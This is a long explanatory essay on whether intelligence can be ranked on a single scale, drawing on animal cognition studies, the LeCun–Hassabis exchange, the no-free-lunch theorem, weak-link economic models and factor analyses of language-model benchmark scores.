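Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles human intelligence, and *strange* to the degree that it does not. A strange mind may be more or less capable than a familiar one. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do on intellectual tasks, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, tests only outward familiarity in speech.

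Octopuses are less familiar to us than dogs in most respects, but they also have to find food, mate and get around in the natural world. AI systems have neither these needs nor the evolutionary history behind them, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI systems the strangest intelligences people have met so far.

This affects how one should read test results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution against concluding too much from a strange mistake, as a critic who assumes a single scale may do when an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. No person would make that mistake, so the critic decides that the classifier is nowhere near human level. But people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about successes, and do not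 take the high IQ scores of language models as proof of general ability.

A defender of the single scale could accept most of this. In Spearman's theory, each test score also depends on a factor specific to that test, so a person with a high *g* can do badly on one test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add a reason to expect larger and odder gaps in machines. Their rule covers only a single task or a small range of tasks. If a system could not do most of what people do, that would still be good evidence that it was less general than people with respect to those tasks.

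The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant system* for a system that exceeds people in at least one intellectual ability and falls below them in others. Her examples are chatbots from the Llama 2 generation, which far outdid people at some things but struggled with tasks that adults find basic, such as counting.

Schneider uses *strict AGI* for a system whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Fixing all of a chatbot's weaknesses would not be enough to produce strict AGI, because developers would also have to make it worse at whatever it already did better than people. AI could therefore surpass people without ever resembling them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top passes the three-quarter mark but climbers can take different paths. They add that intelligence, unlike a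 mountain, has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

Schneider's term comes from *savant syndrome*, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has one extraordinary skill. Some people with the syndrome can name the day of the week for any date across several centuries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic because others have stereotyped them with it. They prefer to say that such people have an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

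### Gardner's intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner also used savants as evidence for his theory of *multiple intelligences*. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalist intelligence for recognising and classifying living things. One of his tests for a separate intelligence was whether brain damage could destroy it and spare the rest. For example, a stroke can leave a composer unable to speak but still able to compose.

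Psychologists who study test scores replied that many of Gardner's abilities correlate. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. They found a large general factor, on which the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests loaded substantially and the bodily tests much less. Gardner objected that the tests relied too much on language and logic, which could have produced some of the overlap.

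Abilities can depend on separate parts of the brain and still go together across a population. Similarly, the heart and lungs are separate organs, and either can fail while the other still works, but people who exercise tend to have both in good condition. The separate abilities suggested by Gardner's cases of brain damage are therefore compatible with *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, which is one of the weaker points in their case.

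### LeCun against Hassabis

Gardner also rejected the idea that the human mind is an all-purpose device. Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about this idea in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, and that people are highly specialised and only appear to be general. He had made a similar claim in an earlier talk, covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, remarking that the only problems people can imagine are the ones people can imagine. A gap in human ability might therefore go unnoticed.

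LeCun used chess as an example. A player has to consider a branching tree of possible moves and replies, and LeCun said people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search much of it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and built 747s.

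The two men were using different standards, both extreme. One requires a general intelligence to do well at a large share of all possible tasks, and no person or machine meets it. The other requires only the ability to learn anything computable given unlimited time and memory. A home computer from the 1980s could qualify, since it could run a program that tries every possible program in turn. Neither standard captures the difference between a person and a pocket calculator that most people have in mind when they call human intelligence general. Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft captures that difference better, because it concerns what people have learned to do with ordinary brains in ordinary lifetimes, far from the tasks they evolved for.

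Losing to a chess program shows that people are not the best possible chess players, but they could still have a broad range of abilities. A generalist may lose to each specialist at that specialist's own task.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

When Hassabis granted that finite systems must specialise, he was referring to the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and in 1997 he and William Macready published one for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. In the learning version, every method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

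Suppose a learner sees whether it rained on each of three days and has to predict the fourth. One rule predicts that the fourth day will be like the third, and another predicts the opposite. After any three days, the fourth can be wet or dry, and each rule is right in exactly one of these cases. Both rules are therefore right for 8 of the 16 possible four-day records, and so is every other rule.

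Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the weather is steady, meaning all four days are wet or all four are dry, and the other 14 records share the remaining probability equally. The first rule is right for both steady records and 6 of the other 14, so it is correct about 71 percent of the time. The opposite rule is right only for the remaining 8, so it is correct about 29 percent of the time. The theorem still holds, but it does not apply here because the records are not equally likely.

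Equal weighting describes a world with almost no patterns. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 1,000 zeros and ones can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Weather, languages and the orbits of planets are far more regular than most such sequences, so a method that looks for regularities can do better than others on many real tasks. The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but it leaves open whether a machine could outdo people at everything they care about. It also does not conflict with Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula gives simple environments more weight.

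Two months after the exchange, LeCun and three colleagues returned to the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They add that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This assumes that the tasks have little in common. Someone who learns arithmetic can use it in both physics and bookkeeping, and they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. When the tasks do not, learning one can make a system worse at another. They therefore doubt that an AI system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will match the best protein specialist.

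They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think the argument for calling human intelligence general is circular, because it defines generality by what humans can do and then presents humans as the model of it. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

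Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. But one system might learn chess in an hour and laundry in a year, while another does the reverse, so ranking them by learning speed requires weighting the tasks, just as ranking them by performance does. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful. The part of their definition about human tasks avoids both problems, because it covers every task people can do, and a system that beats people at all of them ranks above people under any weighting. So researchers who deny that human intelligence is general can still say what it would take to surpass it.

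### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

Comparing animals with humans tests whether one mind can be stronger than another in some abilities and weaker in others. In one famous case, Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, seemed to have a better memory than university students.

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes tests of three chimpanzee mothers and their young, who had all learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared briefly in scattered positions before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts.

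The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is about as long as one eye movement takes, so subjects could not look around the screen. Nine students did worse as the time got shorter, and so did Ayumu's mother, Ai, who scored below the students' average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79 percent of the time, while the students scored roughly 20 to 40 percent.

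But Ayumu had much more practice than the students. He had trained on an earlier version of the task and did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did only one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people matched his accuracy after practice. In another experiment, two students who had practised did substantially better than he had. The blogger Jason Collins, who had publicised Ayumu's victory in 2012, later corrected himself. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, he quotes the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson on the same difference in practice.

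Longer lists may still favour the chimpanzee. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the task online and collected about 16,500 trials from some 170 players. Sixty-six of them came within 5 percentage points of Ayumu's score on five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less. But the online task always used 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so players could work out the last numeral by elimination. With nine numerals, the best player got 18 percent of 174 trials right, whereas Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzee scores of about 80 percent with eight. Roberts and Quillinan conclude that chimpanzees are still ahead, but half of their players did 24 trials or fewer, so the data do not show what people could do after years of training.

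Ayumu's performance with five numerals is therefore not a good example of an ability in which chimpanzees surpass people. It also complicates the idea of a capability profile. The students ranked below him before practice, but people who trained matched or surpassed him, so a comparison has to specify how much training each mind gets.

It also matters what else counts as working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, against about seven for adult people, and put chimpanzees at the level of children aged four or five. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* gives a higher estimate. The chimpanzees in this study searched containers for food and had to remember which they had already tried, with 15 seconds between choices. Some could remember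 at least their last four choices, and the researcher Christoph Völter compared the group's performance to that of seven-year-olds.

### Birds that store food

Food-storing birds are evidence for separate abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter. In tests by Russell Balda and Alan Kamil, these birds still found their stores more often than expected by chance after more than nine months.

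In 1995, Deborah Olson, Kamil and colleagues tested whether nutcrackers have good memories in general by comparing four related species on memory for places and colours. Of the four species, the nutcrackers, which depend heavily on stored seeds, did best with places but not with colours.

The advantage can be even narrower. Biegler, McGregor and colleagues (2001), in *A larger hippocampus is associated with longer-lasting spatial memory*, compared coal tits, which store food, with great tits, which do not. The coal tits remembered locations for longer, but were no better at remembering several locations at once or at telling nearby ones apart. Natural selection seems to have improved one aspect of one kind of memory. A single score for memory, let alone intelligence, would hide this.

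### A general factor across primates

Primates provide evidence on the other side. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland searched the scientific literature for reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. They adjusted for how much each species had been studied. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and one factor summarised much of the difference between species. Species with higher scores on this factor also tended to have larger brains and to learn better in laboratory tests. High scores seem to have evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

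Kelly's claim that there is no single measure of animal intelligence is therefore too strong for primates. The result is weaker evidence about his own list, which includes a parrot and an octopus, because Reader and colleagues compared fairly close relatives on five behaviours. Testing a wider range of animals, and including memory for buried seeds or navigation by echoes, might produce a different result.

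An experiment with young children and apes also shows that one overall score can hide large differences between abilities. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about space, quantity and cause. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children were right about 74 percent of the time and the chimpanzees about half as often.

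In a 2017 review of the animal evidence, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik distinguished a general factor between species, like the one Reader and colleagues found, from one between individuals of the same species. Either can exist without the other. Some of the best evidence for a general factor within a species comes from mice. In a 2003 study, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks, and a single factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation.

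Burkart and colleagues found the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted further tests, especially in primates, of whether the statistical factor really measures it. They think animal minds combine general learning with specialised skills, in proportions that differ between species. Some specialised skills develop more or less automatically, while others are learned deliberately and become automatic with practice. The nutcracker's memory for places may develop more or less automatically, whereas people who trained to match Ayumu had to learn their skill.

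## The view that an exact scale is not needed

Someone can accept that no single number ranks a person, a nutcracker and a chess program, and still think machines could far surpass people, even if nobody can say by how much.

### People and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer no to the title's question, and they grant that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But human intelligence has many limits too, and it still got people to the moon. No single number measures animal intelligence either, yet people far outclass chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar gap could open between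 AI and people.

The comparison shows that a large gap doesn't require an exact scale, but not that AI will create such a gap. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on other claims for that, such as that biological brains have limitations that AI systems lack.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, contrasts people, who can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the moon, with chimpanzees, who survive because people let them. The essay concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in very specific ways, but holds that at some point this stops mattering. Its standard is how far a mind can reshape the world, which is very different from a test score. This standard applies more to groups than to individuals, since no one person could get to the moon without what millions of others had learned and built.

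One kind of mind can be much more powerful than another without being far ahead in most of the abilities that power depends on. In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, young children were far ahead of chimpanzees only on social tasks, such as learning by watching. Social learning lets people build on what earlier generations knew, so it may account for much of the difference in power between the two species. If so, an AI system would not have to beat people at everything to overtake them. But weakness in one important ability may also have kept chimpanzees far behind despite their other abilities, and the same could happen to an AI system.

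### Felten's centre fielder

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so he argues that it makes perfect sense to call them all better centre fielders than him. He adds that a superintelligence would only have to outperform people, not resemble a human mind or have unlimited abilities.

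A mind that is better than another in every dimension dominates it, and this comparison needs no single scale. Felten thinks it is an open question whether machine intelligence will remain a bundle of separate abilities. If it does, he expects machines to overtake people in more and more dimensions, with no single moment at which they become smarter than people.

A reader replied that people know the component skills of playing centre field and can measure them quite objectively, and asked whether the same is true of intelligence. The objection is fair because the rules of baseball limit which skills matter, but nothing similar limits the list of intellectual tasks, so a critic can usually find one more at which the machine loses. The chimpanzee comparison avoids this difficulty because people don't outperform chimpanzees on every task either, but it needs some other standard for "more capable",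 such as power over the world.

### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 1 April 2017) parodies arguments against superhuman AI by giving seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a person. The second is that "human-level largeness" is unclear, since it might refer to height, weight or volume, or perhaps to the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Because there are infinitely many ways to measure size, the argument continues, any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. A footnote includes the concession that lamp posts appear to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

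AGI Friday uses the parody to answer people who say that AI can't reach or pass human level because intelligence has no single dimension. Something is wrong with the parody's argument, since container ships are larger than people. The parody works as a reply to that inference because a word can lack an exact definition and still apply clearly in many cases.

Intelligence may not be much like size. Measures of size tend to agree. A copy of a statue at twice the height has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, and in the same material it weighs eight times as much, so every sensible measure ranks it above the original. A container ship has a different shape from a person, but it is longer, wider, taller and heavier, so no sensible measure ranks the person above it.

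Size also has agreed units. Two people who disagree about what "large" means can still agree that a lamp post is 8 metres tall. And a few measurements cover nearly everything people mean by size. The joke formula with the logarithm uses only height and girth, so it adds no information.

Intelligence resembles size in this respect when the minds are alike. Among human adults, the choice of test battery hardly affects the ranking. The resemblance to size is much weaker when comparing a person with a chess program. Most intellectual abilities have no agreed units, and the list of abilities has no obvious end.

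An AI system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others is better compared to a weather balloon, which can be wider than a person but weigh much less. There is no general answer to which is larger, but someone getting the balloon through a door needs to know its width, and someone carrying it upstairs needs to know its weight. The parody leaves open whether future AI systems will be more like balloons or container ships.

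Another of the seven arguments, that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone, parodies the idea that AI can only ever supplement human intelligence. The argument is true because sizes always add, but it is beside the point. The idea it parodies is weaker than the parody suggests, since combining abilities need not improve on either one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models a person who combines their own judgement with an AI system's but does not properly allow for the overlap between the two. With a moderate overlap, the pair does better than either alone only in a middle range of AI ability. Below that range the AI's advice makes the person's performance worse, and above it the person's involvement makes the AI's performance worse. The middle range disappears when the overlap is large enough.

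### Easwaran's reply

AGI Friday proposes defining artificial general intelligence as the point at which people can no longer identify any way AI is less capable than they are. That point may be hard to find, but only in the way that it is hard to name the day a growing child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

This definition is much stricter than the essay's argument about danger requires. By the same test, adult humans might not count as smarter than chimpanzees, which may have better memory for briefly shown numerals. An AI system could become powerful enough to reshape the world long before people stopped finding weaknesses in it.

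The essay thanks Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who at first disagreed but came to largely agree. A comment below it, apparently his, describes the remaining disagreement. Easwaran expects that AI systems, however skilled, will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to people and actually harm the systems' own aims. He thinks capable systems will learn to work around many of these weaknesses, as people turn on the lights in a dark room. But he expects that a system attempting something really big will run into some tasks it is very bad at.

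Easwaran does not conclude that AI is safe, but he thinks a dangerous AI system would look weirder than most depictions, in which it smoothly solves every problem it meets. AGI Friday also reports his observation that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoid the term AGI and prefer to discuss the particular capabilities that worry them.

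By this point both sides accept that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI could become very powerful. They disagree about how much a few weaknesses would limit an otherwise capable system.

### How one weak step can decide the result

Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system does four of them correctly 95 percent of the time and the fifth only 20 percent of the time. Its average success rate per step is 80 percent, but if failures at different steps are unrelated, the chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.95⁴ × 0.20, or about 16 percent.

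| Reliability of the steps | Average | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 95%, one at 20% | 80% | 16% |
| All five at 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Four at 100%, one at 20% | 84% | 20% |
| All five at 95% | 95% | 77% |

A system that is 80 percent reliable at every step has the same average reliability but succeeds twice as often. Perfecting the four strong steps barely helps, because the project can't succeed more often than its weakest step. Giving that step to someone who is right 95 percent of the time raises the chance of success to about 77 percent.

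The example leaves out repeated attempts. If the system can tell when the weak step has failed, and each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 89 percent of the time. The project then succeeds about 73 percent of the time without outside help. Repeated attempts don't help if the system makes the same mistake every time or can't recognise a correct result. So a low score matters most on tasks where mistakes are hard to notice.

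Economists call this a *weak-link* or *O-ring* model. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the second name refers to the defective rubber seal that caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. Economists now use such models to estimate how much the remaining weak links will limit productivity gains from AI.

The order of the steps can matter as well as their number. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) warns that the share of steps AI can do is a misleading guide to its effects on jobs when the steps depend on one another. Suppose AI can do three of the six steps in a job. If they are the first three, the work passes between AI and a person once. If they are the first, third and fifth, it passes between them five times, and each time someone may have to check or explain what came before.

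### Why people can miss the weak spots

An *uneven profile* is a capability profile that is very high on some tasks and low on others, by human standards. Many writers call it jagged, a term that owes much to a field experiment Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2023. They described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks AI can do well and tasks it can't, and observed that tasks of similar difficulty for people can fall on opposite sides of it.

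Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) looks back at the experiment, which involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On a product-innovation assignment, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more subtasks and worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent higher.

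In a second assignment, consultants had to combine spreadsheet data with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 got the numbers right but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those who had GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who also had the introduction to prompting.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these percentages are weak evidence of what AI can do now, but they are still good evidence about the people who use it. In the five-step example, someone rescues the project by taking over the weak step, which requires knowing which step is weak. Most of the consultants could have taken over here, since the large majority of those working alone got the answer right, but many trusted GPT-4's polished analysis and reached the wrong conclusion.

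In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains mathematically why an average score can mislead people who rely on an AI system. He compares the system to a bridge. The pylons represent the system's knowledge, and the spans represent gaps where its answers are guesses. The longer the span, the less reliable the guess. If spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the first figure but would be right to refuse it based on the second.

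Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80 percent of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why AI systems can keep improving on benchmarks and still fail in ways that surprise people. In the full model, the pylons stand at random points, and the average span the walker experiences is twice the ordinary average, however many pylons there are.

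But weak spots can become less serious even when the ratio stays constant. After one doubling, even the longer spans on Gans's bridge are only 4 metres, well within the walker's limit. With pylons at random points and an average span of 5 metres, his formula implies that about 66 percent of the bridge lies in spans longer than 6 metres. Doubling the pylons reduces this to 31 percent, and doubling them again reduces it to 5 percent. So a system can remain just as uneven relative to its own average while fewer of its weaknesses matter for a given purpose. Even a few weaknesses may still be too many for purposes that tolerate almost no error.

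The model also assumes that improvements fall at random. Developers who know where a system fails can target those gaps, which would make the profile more even. Users with the same knowledge can rely on the system where it is strong and do the rest some other way. Gans shows that such users always get some value from the system, even when relying on it without that knowledge would do more harm than good.

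### Code written and software released

The most detailed field evidence on bottlenecks comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week of the previous year, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were privately using AI.

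Programmers save related changes together as a *commit*, submit groups of commits for review in a *pull request*, and publish a version of the software as a *release*. The study estimated how much each kind of output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted autocomplete tools, which suggest code as someone types, or interactive agents, which write and edit code under a developer's supervision.

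| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues find that commits rise by 180 percent in total when they include the effect of autonomous agents, which work alone on assigned tasks. Releases rise by 30 percent, but that figure excludes autonomous agents because they could not publish releases. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

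Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing and testing, which limits how much of the extra code gets through. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. At any value below 1, a shortage of one input limits the value of the other.

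Under their formula, the limit can be tight. Suppose 1 percent more code would initially raise output at the next stage by 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no change in human effort, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that output by at most 26 percent. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that holding human effort fixed is a significant simplification, since developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing.

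The study is observational, and people may adopt new tools when they are about to work harder. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23 percent, well below the effect of interactive agents. The figures for releases are less reliable. They cover only the minority of developers who had published releases shortly before adopting a tool, and they range from 29 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code to about zero for two other agents. AI tools also tend to write wordier code, which may exaggerate the rise in lines of code.

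New apps became more common in the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need time to find them. Better AI might improve the apps, but it would do less to help people find them faster.

This is good evidence that a large gain at one task can add little to the final result, but weaker evidence that AI's weak spots will last. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to complete because AI isn't good at them. A better system could take over such tasks, and the estimated effect on releases did double between autocomplete and interactive agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that bottlenecks exist but see no reason for them to stop AI near the human level.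 The software data fit this position and Easwaran's equally well, since they cover tools that developers had adopted by the end of 2025 and can't show which bottlenecks later systems will remove.

### Combining models to cover the gaps

Another way to deal with a weak spot is to use a different AI system for that task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each of 19 language models, some in several versions, proposed ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and was scored on the number of acceptable ideas. The models had different strengths. One did well on condensed-matter physics and worse on nanoscience, while another was best at neuroscience and weaker on fundamental physics.

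The simplest combination sent every question in a field to the model that had scored highest in that field. It matched or beat the best single model in every field, but this was almost guaranteed, because Mathur and colleagues had chosen the model for each field using scores on the same questions. It would be fairer to choose the models using one set of questions and test them on another.

In other combinations, five models took turns adding ideas to a shared list. The five highest-scoring models did better together than any model alone. But when Mathur and colleagues required each of the five to come from a different company, which brought in weaker models, the team did worse than the best single model. The scoring rule probably explains part of this, because one bad idea ends the list. A weak model therefore puts the whole run at risk each time it takes a turn, much like the weak step in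 the five-step project.

In the most successful combination, all five models proposed an idea at every turn and another model chose the most promising. A bad idea from one model then did little harm, as long as another had a good one and the selector could recognise it. The method also used far more computing than a single model, and the scoring counted ideas without testing whether any would work in a laboratory. Choosing among the models' ideas also won't remove a weakness that all five share.

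## Do AI models line up on a single scale?

Mathur and colleagues found that language models had different strengths in different scientific fields. But a model that does well on one standard benchmark usually does well on the others. Researchers have studied this pattern with the methods psychologists use on people, treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how closely each pair of columns correlates. They then use *factor analysis* to look for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations. If one factor is enough, a single number for each model predicts most of its scores.

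Nobody designs people to pass IQ tests, but Krakauer notes that AI developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much of the same internet text as competing models, and know the main benchmarks in advance. The data also have gaps. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the cells in the table are empty because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting scores on the older ones.

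### How many numbers describe a model?

The first studies reached different results. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which seemed to correspond to reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found one dominant factor. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the average correlation between the tests in that study was 0.73. Krakauer writes that the factor accounts for about 66 percent of the variation, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos give 85 percent in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026).

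The two results may be compatible. Burnell and colleagues warned that their factors would depend on the tasks included. Three factors can also have a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. Ilić and Gignac were also cautious about what their factor measured. Krakauer reports that they called it general *achievement* because it resembled crystallised knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

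Later studies also mostly find that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 using rank correlation, which considers only the order in which each benchmark places the models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was only slightly higher for benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for benchmarks from different categories (0.68).

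Some of those correlations are based on as few as five models, and Epoch AI warns that they also depend on how far apart the models were released. One benchmark has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the dominant dimension from models' benchmark scores. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the nearest matches in the data. The first principal component captured about half the variation in scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight of roughly similar size.

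The second component was only borderline distinguishable from chance. It put positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on understanding video and the hardest mathematics. When Epoch AI ranked the models on it, the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five all came from OpenAI, so the component was named after a colleague's remark, "it's Claude".

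Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Its 2,604 scores fill 23.3 percent of the cells. They conclude that the table is effectively of *rank two*, meaning that two numbers for each model and two weights for each benchmark are enough to predict the scores. After some rescaling, a model's predicted score on a benchmark is its first number times the benchmark's first weight, plus its second number times the second weight.

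To find the rank, they hid some of the known scores and predicted them, varying how many numbers described each model. The error was lowest with two numbers and rose with more, because the extra numbers start to fit noise in the data. They also analyzed smaller tables with no missing scores. For 42 models with scores on the same four benchmarks, one component explained 90 percent of the variation and two explained 98 percent. On thirteen benchmarks, two components explained 96 percent, but only six models had scores on all thirteen. Six models can differ in at most five independent directions, so two components would explain at least 40 percent of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

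The best method that could predict every missing score was off by a median of 4.6 percentage points on hidden scores. Predictions from only five well-chosen benchmarks were off by 3.9 points on the rest of a model's public scores. A few tests can therefore largely predict a newly released model's other results.

The first of the two numbers tracks overall capability. The second separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search, and does not track overall capability. It partly matches Epoch AI's second component. Four of the five models at its coding end are versions of Claude, and competition mathematics is at the other end. But the two analyses use overlapping public scores, so neither independently confirms the other. Using two numbers gave the best predictions, but the table of scores is sparse and weighted towards mathematics, coding, agent tasks and knowledge,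 so the analysis could easily miss an ability that affected only a few of the 133 benchmarks.

### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer finds that one component explains 90 percent of the variation among the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, and he contrasts this with the 40 to 60 percent usual in people. But his models range from Llama 2 to much more capable systems released more than a year later. Such a wide range of ability makes test scores correlate strongly, as would happen if small children and adults were tested together. The higher figure therefore does not show that AI models have more of a general ability than people do.

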